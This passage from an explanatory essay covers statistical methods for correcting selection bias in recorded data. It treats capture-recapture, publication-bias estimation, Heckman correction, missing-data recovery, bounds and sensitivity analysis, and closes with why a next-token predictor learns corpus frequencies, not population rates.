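The usual remedy is to divide the population into groups whose members have about the same chance of being recorded, estimate each group separately, and add up the estimates. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012), in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, point out that equal chances are not strictly necessary. For example, one organisation might mainly record victims who lived near its office, and another mainly older victims. If age is unrelated to distance from the office, the two-source estimate is still valid, even though neither list is representative.

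Copying makes the estimate too low. Suppose source B also copies 100 failures from source A that it had not found itself. B's total rises to 400 and the overlap to 160, so the estimated number of failures falls from 2,000 to 1,000. If B instead avoids stories that A has already run, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. If B had 300 failures but shared only 30 with A, the estimate would be 4,000.

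The odds ratio between being in A and being in B, written θ, measures this dependence. The number of units in neither source is then

θ × (number only in A) × (number only in B) / (number in both)

Independence means θ = 1. The next table applies other values to the invented sources, using the same θ for successes and failures.

| Dependence (θ) | Estimated failures | Estimated successes | Success rate |
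|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,320 | 990 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 3,360 | 1,020 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 6,080 | 1,060 | 14.8% |

All four rows fit the observed counts exactly, so two lists are not enough to determine which is right. The estimated number of successes barely changes from row to row because the sources had already found nearly all of them.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, took values of θ from other countries. The United States Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two official lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people over eight years, assuming that the lists were independent. Independence was doubtful because 26 states had relied entirely on public media to identify deaths for one of the lists, and killings that drew media coverage were probably more likely to appear on the other list too. Lum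 and Ball measured the dependence between lists of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, using at least three lists for each country, and found that most pairs were positively dependent. Applying similar values to the American lists raised the estimate to about 10,000, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4. The higher estimate depends on American record-keeping being similar to that of countries at war, although the five countries gave similar results.

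### Matching errors and units with no chance of recording

The method also requires the analyst to recognise when two sources describe the same unit. If a third of the 60 shared failures go unmatched, perhaps because one newspaper used a firm's trading name and the other its legal name, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 3,000. The success rate would then appear to be 25%. False matches lower the estimate. The tutorial *Multiple systems estimation* assumes in its simulation that this matching has already succeeded, and notes that matching is a difficult problem in itself.

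Jewell and colleagues add that some deaths may have no chance of appearing on any list, and that "no statistical cleverness can uncover such deaths". These deaths would violate the positivity condition. The estimate of 2,000 failures likewise leaves out any firm that neither newspaper would ever cover.

### What researchers have found in event reports

Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, applied capture-recapture to Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of conflict in Africa. They estimated that the two agencies together reported about 76% of conflict events. The share that both missed was much smaller for more significant events, and both agencies were more likely to cover an event if it was deadly, large or met with government repression. If the agencies also followed each other's reports, the true coverage was lower than 76%.

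News can be more complete than official records when the event is striking enough. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates with a database that a newspaper compiled from news reports. According to Pacific Standard's *How Many People Are Really Killed by Police in the United States?*, the certificates identified 523 people killed by police in 2015, the news database listed 1,086, and 487 were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 523 × 1,086 / 487 ≈ 1,166 deaths. The news database therefore contained about 93% of the deaths and the certificates about 45%.

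The most recent large application concerns migrants who died on the sea route from North Africa to Italy and Malta. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used a United Nations database of 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. They sorted the sources cited in the database into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and campaign groups, and the media. Their model divides incidents into unobserved types, each with its own reporting probabilities and usual death toll, and treats the four lists as independent within each type.

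The model estimates that the database contains 53% to 72% of incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. An incident with few deaths had a little over a 60% chance of being reported, compared with about 75% for one with many deaths. Dividing the median estimates gives about 11 deaths per unrecorded incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one. Using only the records would therefore overstate the average number of deaths per incident and understate the total.

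Zens and Sigman warn that their assumptions are untestable. If the media repeat other sources' reports even among incidents of the same type, the estimates are too low. The four lists also come from one team's records, so an incident with no media source listed may still have been in the news. Zens and Sigman say it is uncertain whether the resulting error makes the estimated number of deaths too high or too low.

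### Using three or more sources

With a third list, the analyst can estimate some of the dependence between lists. Three lists divide the recorded units into seven groups: one on all three lists, three on exactly two, and three on exactly one. These seven counts are just enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related, provided the analyst assumes that the relationship between two lists is the same for units on the third list as for units not on it.

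A later count supported one such estimate. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe a study of the 1999 war in Kosovo, in which four lists contained 4,400 identified victims. From the overlaps, the study estimated 10,356 victims, with a 95% confidence interval from 9,002 to 12,122. An organisation that later tried to list every victim documented 9,030 killings and 1,200 missing people, or 10,230 in total.

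Peru's case is more disputed. Three lists of people killed or disappeared between 1980 and 2000 contained 24,692 cases. Human rights groups had believed, partly from their own data, that the state was responsible for most of them. A truth commission's researchers estimated 69,280 victims, including 31,331 killed by the Shining Path guerrillas and 20,458 by the state. About 80% of the recorded cases attributed to Shining Path appeared only on the commission's own list, so correcting for uneven recording changed which side seemed to have killed more people.

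For the same reason, the estimate for Shining Path's victims rests on relatively little overlap. Jewell and colleagues calculated an estimate from each pair of the Peruvian lists and got 14,000, 56,000 and 99,000. The lowest is well below the number of cases already documented, so at least some of the lists must violate the assumptions of the two-source method. Four lists allow more than 32,000 statistical models of how the lists depend on one another, and plausible models can give very different totals. Jewell and colleagues conclude that published confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty, and that a well-documented minimum may sometimes be more useful than an estimate.

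### A literature selected on its own results

Published research is also a corpus in which recording depends on the outcome. Each study is a unit, its result is the outcome, and publication is the recording. Researchers may not submit disappointing results, and journals may reject them.

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, show how to estimate this selection from the published results. Each study produces an estimate of some effect and a *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives z. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Andrews and Kasy write p(z) for the probability that a study with result z gets published. If the true effect, also divided by the standard error, is ω, the distribution of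 published results is

f(z | ω, published) = p(z) × φ(z − ω) / E[p(Z) | ω]

Here φ is the bell curve of chance variation around the true effect, and the denominator is the average probability that a study of that effect is published. Publication raises or lowers each part of the curve in proportion to p(z).

A replication repeats a published experiment with new participants. Suppose that researchers run 1,000 experiments and that somebody later repeats each one with the same number of participants. Both attempts at an experiment are equally likely to give a significant result, so only the first should be significant about as often as only the second. Suppose also that journals publish every significant original result and a tenth of the others.

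| Original result | Replication result | All experiments | Published originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Significant | 300 | 300 |
| Significant | Not significant | 200 | 200 |
| Not significant | Significant | 200 | 20 |
| Not significant | Not significant | 300 | 30 |

Among published originals, the two middle rows contain 200 and 20 experiments. They would be equal without selection, so an insignificant result must have been a tenth as likely to be published as a significant one. Andrews and Kasy extend this reasoning to every value of z and to replications of a different size from the original. The reasoning requires that publication depended on the original result and not on the replication's, so it would fail if, for example, journals published replications only when they contradicted famous findings.

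The method identifies p(z) only up to scale, so it gives the ratios between publication probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. If researchers had run 2,000 such experiments, and journals had published half of the significant results and a twentieth of the others, the last column would be the same. Doubling p(z) everywhere doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so their ratio doesn't change.

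Ratios of publication rates are enough to correct the shares of significant and insignificant results. Significant results make up 500 of the 550 published originals, or 91%. Counting each insignificant result ten times gives 500 of each kind, which recovers the true share of one half. To find out how many experiments were never published, an analyst would need an outside figure, such as a count from a register of started experiments.

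Most fields have few replications, so Andrews and Kasy offer a second method that uses a *meta-study*, a collection of published estimates and their standard errors. The method assumes that the true effects are unrelated to the standard errors. Without selection, estimates from small studies should then have the same distribution as those from large studies, apart from extra noise.

Suppose the true effect is 1 in every study, and journals again publish significant results ten times as readily as others. A large study with a standard error of 0.25 nearly always gets a significant result, so published estimates from such studies average 1.01. A small study with a standard error of 1 gets one only if its estimate is about twice the true effect or larger, apart from rare large negative results, so published estimates from these studies average 1.88. How published estimates vary with the standard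 error identifies p(z), once more only up to scale.

### Estimates for economics and psychology

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to two replication projects, one covering 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals and the other covering 100 psychology experiments, of which 73 had suitable statistics. The table gives the estimated probability of publication relative to that of a result significant at the 5% level.

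| Original result | Using replications | Using originals only |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Psychology, significant at 10% but not at 5% | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Based on the replication estimates, significant results in economics were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In psychology, results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times as likely to be published as those not significant at the 10% level. The economics ratio is imprecise because it is the inverse of the relative publication probability of insignificant results, and the standard error of that probability, 2.8 percentage points, is almost as large as the estimate. A ratio of about 12 would also be consistent with the data.

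Given p(z), the corrected estimate for a single study is the true effect at which half of all published results would be lower than the one observed. If significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, a z of 2.2 shrinks to about 1.1, while a z of 5 hardly changes. Correcting for the selection estimated in economics reduced the number of confidence intervals that excluded zero from 16 of 18 to 6. In psychology, the number fell from 62 of 73 to 28.

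The corrected estimates for economics were fairly close to the replication results. Those for psychology were close for studies with a small original z, but less close for studies with a large one.

Andrews and Kasy also examined 1,000 estimates from 37 studies of how minimum wages affect employment. Insignificant results were about 30% as likely to appear in this literature as significant findings of job losses were. Correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect.

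### Objections to the publication estimates

Low replication rates do not by themselves prove selective publication. Andrews and Kasy calculate that, even if journals published everything, the share of significant results that replicate could be anywhere from 2.5% to nearly 100%, depending on the true effects. Their method avoids this problem by comparing how often only the original result is significant with how often only the replication is.

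The economics replicators picked the most important significant finding from each paper, so the economics estimate is the relative chance that a result was published and then chosen for replication. Critics argued that some of the psychology replications had departed from the original procedures. When Andrews and Kasy kept only replications whose plans the original researchers had approved, they estimated somewhat weaker selection.

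The meta-study method is more open to doubt. Researchers often choose a study's size based on the effect they expect. If they use small samples where they expect large effects, small studies will report larger effects even if journals publish everything, and the method will wrongly detect selection. Andrews and Kasy call the independence assumption strong, and defend it by noting that the two methods agree where both are possible. This agreement is useful evidence for the assumption in laboratory experiments, although both methods use the same original studies. It is weaker evidence for the assumption in observational research on a subject like the minimum wage, where there are no replications to compare.

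The minimum-wage results also depend on the model. The main version estimates that significant findings of job gains were 70% as likely to appear as significant findings of job losses. Assuming normally distributed true effects reduces the estimate to 23%, and a method that makes no assumption about their distribution gives 117%.

Researchers may also run several analyses and report only the most significant (*p-hacking*). The chance that a result appears then depends on the results of the other analyses, which the basic model does not allow for. In their appendix, Andrews and Kasy use replications to extend the model to such cases, and their tests never rejected the basic version. No version corrects errors in the studies themselves, so if every study omits the same confounder, the corrected estimates will still be biased.

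### What a text predictor would have to link

Both methods depend on relations between documents, which a count of words or articles does not capture. To use capture-recapture on the invented sources, a text predictor would have to match articles in sources A and B that describe the same firm, possibly under different names. It would also have to track which source each article came from. Ten articles about a firm in one newspaper count as one report, and a local paper's rewrite of an agency story is not an independent report.

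Preparing training data can remove some of this evidence. If developers discard publishers' names, the text may no longer show which source reported what. Deduplication can also delete independent reports with similar wording. If it removed source B's notices for 20 of the 60 shared failures, B's count would fall to 280 and the overlap to 40, raising the estimate from 2,000 failures to 2,800.

To use the replication method, the predictor would have to match each original study with its replication, put both results on the same scale, and determine whether the replication would have been published regardless of its result. The meta-study method does not need these pairs, but the predictor would have to collect estimates and standard errors from many papers on comparable questions and detect how the estimates vary with the standard errors.

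Sometimes one document already links the relevant studies. The two replication projects reported their results together, and a predictor trained on Andrews and Kasy's article could repeat their estimates without comparing any studies. For most subjects, nobody has published such an analysis, so a predictor could correct for missing reports only if it learned to combine the separate documents itself.

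## Stronger assumptions, bounds and sensitivity analysis

When success affects coverage, Theorem 1 rules out recovering the success rate of funded firms from the corpus alone. An analyst who has neither outside figures for a correction nor a second source for capture-recapture can then get an exact answer only by assuming more than a graph can express, such as that profits follow a bell curve. An analyst unwilling to assume that much can still work out which success rates remain possible, or how the estimate varies with the assumed coverage of successes and failures.

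### Heckman's correction

Heckman's study of women's wages led to the best-known correction of this kind. The method works for any outcome measured on a scale, such as a firm's profit. It uses one equation for the outcome and another for selection:

profit = μ + u

a firm gets coverage if a + e > 0

Here μ is the average profit of all firms, and a measures how strongly a firm's known features attract coverage. The terms u and e stand for everything the analyst has not measured. Heckman's key assumption is that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, so that each has a bell curve and one number, the correlation ρ, describes how they are related. If σ is the standard deviation of profit and e has a standard deviation of 1, then

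average profit of covered firms = μ + ρσ × φ(a) / Φ(a)

Φ(a) is the probability of coverage, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. The ratio φ(a) / Φ(a) is large when coverage is unlikely. A firm that gets coverage despite a low probability must have an unusually high e, and if ρ is positive, its profit is probably high too.

Suppose profits average $2 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and ρ is 0.5. Writers cover half of the firms in towns with a business newspaper and 5% of firms elsewhere. The ratio φ(a) / Φ(a) is 0.80 in the newspaper towns and 2.06 elsewhere, so average profits in the corpus are $3.6 million and $6.1 million. An analyst who knows the coverage rates can recover the population average from these figures. The corpus averages differ by $2.53 million and the ratios by 1.265, so ρσ is $2 million. Subtracting 0.80 × $2 million from $3.6 million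 gives the correct average of $2 million.

This calculation needs a variable that affects coverage but not profit, and the newspapers serve as that variable. If firms in newspaper towns earned $1 million more than the others, the same steps would give an average of about $3.6 million for all firms, when the true averages are $3 million in newspaper towns and $2 million elsewhere. Without such a variable, only the curvature of φ(a) / Φ(a) separates selection from a real difference in profits. The curve is nearly straight over much of its range, so the estimates become unstable.

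The calculation also requires the coverage rates, and therefore a list of all the firms. Heckman had data on women without jobs. Qiu and colleagues point out that, in his terminology, such data are *censored*, whereas data are *truncated* if the unselected units are missing entirely. Most firms that nobody wrote about are missing entirely.

### Reconstructing a distribution from one part of it

*Truncated statistics* is the study of how to infer a whole distribution from a sample that omits part of it. Suppose writers cover every firm with a profit above $5 million and no others. If profits are normally distributed, the logarithm of their density is a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, so the analyst can find the whole curve from the part above $5 million.

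With the same average of $2 million and standard deviation of $4 million, firms with profits near $6 million are 80.4% as common as firms near $5 million, and firms near $7 million are 75.5% as common as those near $6 million. An analyst can recover the average and standard deviation from these two ratios without knowing how many firms are missing. The logarithms of the ratios are −0.219 and −0.281. They differ by −0.0625, which equals −1/σ², so σ is 4. The slope of the curve's logarithm at 5.5 is −(5.5 − μ)/σ², which equals −0.219 only if μ is 2.

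The result is sensitive to small errors because the analyst extrapolates from the upper tail to the middle. If the second ratio were 77% instead of 75.5%, the estimated average profit would be $0.4 million instead of $2 million.

Qiu and colleagues use this idea to study the *average treatment effect*, which for the firms would be the average difference that funding makes to profit. They assume that measured features account for all confounding. An explanation of the corpus then has three parts:

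- how likely each kind of firm is to get funding
- how profits would be distributed with and without it
- how likely each firm is to be recorded, given its features, funding and profit

The analyst decides in advance which versions of each part to allow. Qiu and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that the average effect is recoverable if and only if any two allowed explanations with different average effects produce different corpora. This condition is close to the definition of recoverability, except that the assumptions are restrictions on distributions rather than a graph. Finding restrictions that meet the condition is the harder task.

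One of their results covers deterministic selection, where each unit's probability of being recorded is either 0 or 1. Densities must have the form e^f, where f is a polynomial. The normal distribution belongs to this family, with a polynomial of degree two. Every kind of firm must also have some minimum chance of getting funding and of not getting it. The proof compares two explanations of the same corpus:

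1. Densities of this form are never zero, so any gap in the corpus must come from selection. Both explanations therefore leave out the same region.
2. Outside that region, both explanations record every firm. For firms with given features and funding, their profit densities must therefore be proportional.
3. The logarithms of the two densities then differ by a constant over a whole stretch of profits. The difference is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is constant at infinitely many points is constant everywhere.
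4. Each density has a total area of 1, so the two must be identical, including in the region that nobody recorded.

The same argument applies to the distribution of the firms' features, so the two explanations imply the same average effect. The argument requires the corpus to include a continuous range of profits for both funded and unfunded firms.

Another result allows recording to be random, provided every unit's probability of being recorded exceeds some fixed minimum. Selection can then change the relative frequency of two profit levels only by a limited factor. The ratio between two normal curves with different averages grows without limit in the tails, so selection cannot make them look the same. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to three other families of distributions, including the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. The proof for the Laplace case has a gap, because it assumes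 that two Laplace curves with different averages also have different spreads. If the spreads are equal, the ratio levels off in the tails, and a suitable recording rule can make the two populations produce the same corpus.

Even for normal distributions, the guarantee may depend on very few firms. Suppose profits average $2 million, and the probability of coverage rises by about 13% with each additional $1 million until it reaches 100% at $15.2 million. Profits in the corpus then almost exactly follow a normal distribution with an average of $4 million. The corpus would look nearly the same if profits averaged $4 million and writers covered 22% of firms at every profit level. With 10,000 firms, each corpus would include about 2,200. The two would differ noticeably only above $15.2 million, where one would have about five firms and the other about six.

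### Why assumptions about shape are hard to defend for text

Qiu and colleagues assume continuous outcomes, but many outcomes in text are categories, such as success or failure, or guilty or not guilty. A yes-or-no outcome has no curve to extend, and any success rate from 0% to 100% is a valid distribution, so the two populations in Bareinboim and colleagues' Lemma 1 remain indistinguishable.

When the outcome is continuous, the result for deterministic selection requires writers to cover every firm whose outcome falls in the recorded region. A hospital may follow this kind of rule by admitting every patient above some temperature, but writers rarely do. For example, a business editor with a slow week will print stories that a busier editor would drop.

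The analyst must also know the shape of the population's distribution, including the unrecorded part. Failed firms might form a separate cluster with large losses, which would not show up in the profits of successful firms. So even if a bell curve fits the recorded firms perfectly, that is not evidence that the other firms lie on the same curve.

Qiu and colleagues' tests suggest caution even when the assumptions hold. They took body mass index and diabetes status from 10,000 real health records, generated an outcome that met their conditions, and applied a selection rule that kept about 2,500 people. Their estimators came much closer to the true effect than the alternatives they tried, but some bias remained. They suspect this was because there were few comparable people with and without diabetes.

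### Firms with missing outcomes

Sometimes the corpus mentions every firm but gives the outcomes of only some, for example when it includes a directory of all 10,000 firms. Mohan and Pearl's graphs, which have an indicator for each incomplete variable, show what the analyst can do with such a directory.

The easy case is data *missing at random*, meaning that the gaps depend only on variables recorded for every unit. The analyst can then reweight, as with census figures. This works for the firms if writers choose which firms' outcomes to report based only on location, and the directory lists every firm's location.

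Extra variables that help fill gaps, such as location, are called *auxiliary variables*. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) gives a rule for choosing them. Apart from some unusual exceptions, if any set of the candidate variables is sufficient, then so is the set of complete candidates that causally affect a variable of interest or its chance of being missing. Adding complete variables that are only correlated with these is never necessary and can do harm.

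Auxiliary variables often have gaps too. According to Mathur, Seaman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional means under missingness-not-at-random with incomplete auxiliary variables*, researchers commonly treat such data as missing at random anyway, although incomplete auxiliary variables usually fail to make this true. They propose a different formula:

average Y given x = Σ (average Y given x and w, among complete records) × P(w | x, among records that give x and w), summed over the values w

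In the earlier example, 60% of funded firms are in the capital, where 16.7% succeed, and 25% of the others succeed. Writers report outcomes for half of the capital's firms and 5% of the others, regardless of success, and the directory gives the location of a random 40% of firms. The success rate among complete records is 17.2%. The formula takes the two success rates from the complete records but the mix of locations from every firm whose location is known, which gives the correct rate of 20%.

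The formula works here because, among firms in the same location, success does not affect whether writers report a firm's outcome. It would fail if writers preferred to report successes.

### Values that hide themselves

A variable is *self-censoring* if its own value affects whether it is missing. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey in which very rich and very poor people are reluctant to state their incomes. However large the survey, it would not reveal the distribution of incomes, because the people who refused could have any incomes. More generally, Mohan and Pearl show in Theorem 3 that a variable's distribution is not recoverable from the graph if an arrow links the variable to its own missingness indicator.

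An auxiliary variable can sometimes solve the problem. Suppose the directory states whether each firm has an experienced founder, and half of all firms do. As in the earlier example, 25% of these firms succeed, compared with 5% of the others. Writers report the outcomes of half of the successes and 5% of the failures, regardless of experience. Among firms with reported outcomes, 83.3% of successes and 44.1% of failures have an experienced founder. Since writers ignored experience, the same percentages hold for all successes and all failures. If p is the overall success rate, then

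0.5 = 0.833 × p + 0.441 × (1 − p)

The solution is p = 15%, which is correct. Mohan and Pearl do the same calculation with matrices, using work experience to recover the distribution of income. An earlier section also used it to recover the overall success rate from the funded share of firms. Experience is a better variable than funding because it differs more between successes and failures. An error of one percentage point in the share of experienced founders changes the estimate by about 2.5 points, compared with about 5 points for the same error in the funded share.

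This does not contradict the theorem. The graph allows experience to affect success but does not require it to. If experience made no difference, half of successes and half of failures would have an experienced founder, and every value of p would solve the equation. Recovery therefore requires the share of experienced founders to differ between successes and failures. The graph does not guarantee this difference, but the analyst can check for it among the firms with reported outcomes.

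Luo and Geng (2025) show in *Discussion on "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* that the auxiliary variable may itself be self-censoring. They consider two yes-or-no outcomes, such as the firms' success and layoffs, each of which can affect whether it is reported but not whether the other is. Suppose that 40% of the firms with known layoff status had layoffs, and that among those whose success or failure is also known, 20% of successes and 60% of failures did. Then half of the firms with known layoff status must have succeeded, because only an equal mix of 20% and 60% gives 40%.

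The analyst can repeat the calculation with the two outcomes swapped. The results, together with the number of firms for which neither outcome is known, determine the whole distribution. The method works only if success and layoffs are associated among firms with both outcomes reported, which the analyst can test.

Recovery can fail if reporting one outcome makes a writer more or less likely to report the other. Luo and Geng show that another measurement, taken before or after the two outcomes, can help in this case. For example, an earlier report on a firm's finances could help recover the distribution of success, and success could then help recover the distribution of layoffs.

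*A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) extends the approach to more outcomes under a *completeness* assumption. With categorical variables, this means roughly that the auxiliary variables must distinguish all the outcome's possible values. If firms can fail, be acquired or go public, a yes-or-no variable such as experience is not enough, because it gives one equation for two unknown shares.

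In *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) reply to Luo and Geng's comments on their article. They agree that self-censoring matters in practice and that auxiliary variables can help, but maintain that a graph with self-censoring never allows *nonparametric* recovery, meaning recovery without restrictions beyond those in the graph. Luo and Geng add the restrictions that the outcomes have two values and are associated.

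The weakest assumption is that writers ignore the auxiliary variable. Suppose they report the outcomes of 6% of failed firms with experienced founders, instead of 5%, perhaps because those founders are better known. The share of reported failures with an experienced founder rises from 44.1% to 48.6%, and the estimated success rate falls from 15% to 3.9%. That rate is believable, so the mistake could go unnoticed. If writers reported 10% of these failures, the estimate would be negative, which would reveal the mistake.

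Nabi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the recoverable models in their article. Each model assumes that certain measured variables account for the link between a value and whether it is missing, but unmeasured common causes often seem more likely. They ask whether researchers make this assumption because they believe it or because they want an answer. Since no single model may be plausible, they suggest running the analysis under many models and comparing the results.

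### Bounds that need no assumption about the writers

An analyst can avoid such assumptions by calculating the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, reviews this approach, which Manski developed from 1989 onwards. Manski's example was a study that interviewed homeless people and tried to find them six months later to learn how many had homes. The researchers could not find everyone. The share with homes is

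(share with homes among people found × share found) + (share with homes among the others × share not found)

The only quantity missing from the data is the share with homes among people who were not found, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the *worst-case bounds*, which can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

Suppose the analyst knows that there are 5,000 funded firms. The corpus contains 500 successes and 200 failures. If the other 4,300 all failed, the success rate is 10%, and if they all succeeded, it is 96%.

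Outside figures can narrow this range. Suppose first that the analyst has no corpus and knows only that half of all firms have funding and 15% of all firms succeed. The success rate of funded firms is then between 0% and 30%. It is 0% if no funded firm succeeds. It is 30% if every successful firm is funded, because funded successes are then 15% of all firms, and funded firms are half of all firms.

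An analyst who also knows that there are 10,000 firms can use the counts in the corpus to bound the success rate among funded firms. There are 1,500 successes in total. The corpus contains 500 funded successes and 250 unfunded ones, so between 500 and 1,250 of all successes are funded. Dividing by the 5,000 funded firms gives a success rate between 10% and 25%.

| What the analyst knows | Lowest success rate of funded firms | Highest |
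|---|---|---|
| Half of firms have funding and 15% succeed | 0% | 30% |
| Corpus counts and the number of funded firms | 10% | 96% |
| All of the above | 10% | 25% |
| All of the above, and coverage depends only on success | 20% | 20% |

The bounds in the third row leave open whether funded firms succeed more often than unfunded ones. The two groups are the same size and the overall success rate is 15%, so their success rates must add up to 30%. If 25% of funded firms succeed, 5% of unfunded firms do, and if 10% of funded firms succeed, 20% of unfunded firms do. The unfunded rate therefore lies between 5% and 20%. Reporting only separate bounds for the two rates would omit the fact that they cannot both be at their upper limits.

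Molinari recommends starting with the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each contributes. For example, the analyst might assume that writers cover funded successes at least as readily as unfunded ones, because investors employ publicists. There can then be at most 1,000 funded successes, which narrows the range to 10% to 20%. The opposite assumption, that writers cover unfunded successes at least as readily, gives a range of 20% to 25% and implies that funded firms succeed more often.

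The direction of the association depends on how much more readily writers cover funded successes than unfunded ones. If each group had 750 successes, their success rates would be equal, and writers would have covered 500 of the funded successes and 250 of the unfunded ones. Funded firms therefore succeed more often unless writers cover funded successes at least twice as readily. An analyst who doubts that the preference is so strong can conclude that the association is positive without knowing anything about how writers treat failures.

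The true rate may lie outside these bounds if the corpus contains false outcomes or duplicate firms, or if the register defines success differently.

Worst-case bounds are less useful for outcomes without a natural limit. A few unrecorded firms with enormous profits or losses could make the average profit almost anything. Molinari explains that medians and other quantiles can still have bounds, but bounding the median requires data on at least half of the units. The corpus covers only 14% of funded firms, so it can't bound their median profit.

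Data may also bound the answers to causal questions. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented drug trial in which 49% of treated men and 21% of untreated men survive. The trial alone shows that between 28% (the difference between the two rates) and 49% of men would survive only with the drug. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that the share is exactly 49%.

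Zaffalon and colleagues write that selection bias is basically unexplored for questions without an exact answer. Their algorithm fits a causal model to the selected data many times from random starting points, then reports the range of answers from the models that fit. Each of these answers is possible, so the range lies within the true bounds, but it may be too narrow if there are too few runs.

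### How the estimate depends on the recording ratio

*Sensitivity analysis* starts with a model that gives a single answer and then varies the most doubtful assumption. For the firms, this is the recording ratio, r, or how many times as likely writers are to cover a success as a failure. If r is the same for funded and unfunded firms, the analyst can divide each group's odds of success in the corpus by r, as before. With r = 5, the odds for funded firms fall from 2.5 to 0.5, which is a success rate of 33%.

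| Recording ratio (r) | Success rate, funded | Success rate, unfunded | Success rate, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 5.3% | 8.1% |

The range of r should come from evidence about coverage, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the results it produces. A direct method is to take firms from lists that do not depend on the press and look them up in the corpus. Suppose the analyst draws 100 successes from a stock exchange's records and 400 failures from a bankruptcy register, and finds 50 of the successes and 20 of the failures in the corpus. The coverage rates are 50% and 5%, so r is about 10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 16. Over that interval, the success rate for funded firms is between 14% and 29%. Mohan and Pearl mention a similar method for surveys, in which researchers track down a random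 sample of nonrespondents.

Other studies can suggest a ratio, but they may concern different kinds of firms or records. For example, the ratio of about 2.8 in Qu's startup data is probably too low for the firms here, partly because a usable public record requires less attention than a news article.

Rough outside knowledge can also rule out some values of r. If experts agree that between 10% and 20% of all firms succeed, r must be between about 7 and 16. Knowing only that there are 10,000 firms rules out any r above about 22, because a higher r would require writers to have covered more successes than exist.

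A report should give the estimates for the whole range and explain why the range is reasonable. The value of r at which a conclusion would change is also useful. For example, most funded firms fail if r is above 2.5, because their odds of success are then below 1. Readers who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that most funded firms fail. Even Qu's ratio of 2.8 would narrowly support this conclusion, with a success rate of 47%.

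The analyst should keep this range separate from sampling error. With r fixed at 10, sampling error gives funded firms a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 23%. Varying r from 5 to 20 moves the estimate from 33% to 11%. The range from 11% to 33% is not a confidence interval, and its middle is not a best estimate unless there is evidence that the middle values of r are more likely.

Using one ratio r for both groups guarantees that funded firms appear more successful, because the odds ratio stays at 2.25 whatever r is. An analyst comparing the groups should therefore vary r separately for each. The next table shows the success rate of funded firms minus that of unfunded firms, in percentage points.

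| | r = 5 for unfunded firms | r = 10 for unfunded firms | r = 20 for unfunded firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5 for funded firms | +15.2 | +23.3 | +28.1 |
| r = 10 for funded firms | +1.8 | +10.0 | +14.7 |
| r = 20 for funded firms | −7.1 | +1.1 | +5.8 |

The difference is negative only when r is 20 for funded firms and 5 for unfunded ones. In general, the order of the two groups reverses when the ratio for funded firms is more than 2.25 times the ratio for unfunded firms. This could happen if investors kept their failures out of the news. To find out, the analyst would have to look up funded and unfunded failures separately in a bankruptcy register that records who the investors were.

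## What a text predictor is trained to report

An analyst who applies the corrections described so far knows that the corpus is a selected sample. A language model learns from the same documents, but developers train it only to predict the text that comes next. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the corpus, whatever the population was like.

### Why the best prediction is the corpus frequency

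A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole document. If document x has frequency p(x) in the corpus and probability q(x) under the model, the expected loss per document is

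−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is never negative and equals zero only if q matches p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns each document a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. The population's frequencies do not appear in the formula.

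Suppose the firms corpus consists of one short report on each of the 1,175 firms, giving its funding and then its outcome. On reports about funded firms, a model that gives success a probability of 71.4% has an average loss of 0.60 on the outcome (using natural logarithms). A model that gives success its true population rate of 20% has an average loss of 1.21, so training would push it away from that rate. If successful firms get six articles each and failed firms two, as in an earlier example, the prediction with the lowest loss rises to 88.2%, because the loss is averaged over articles rather than firms.

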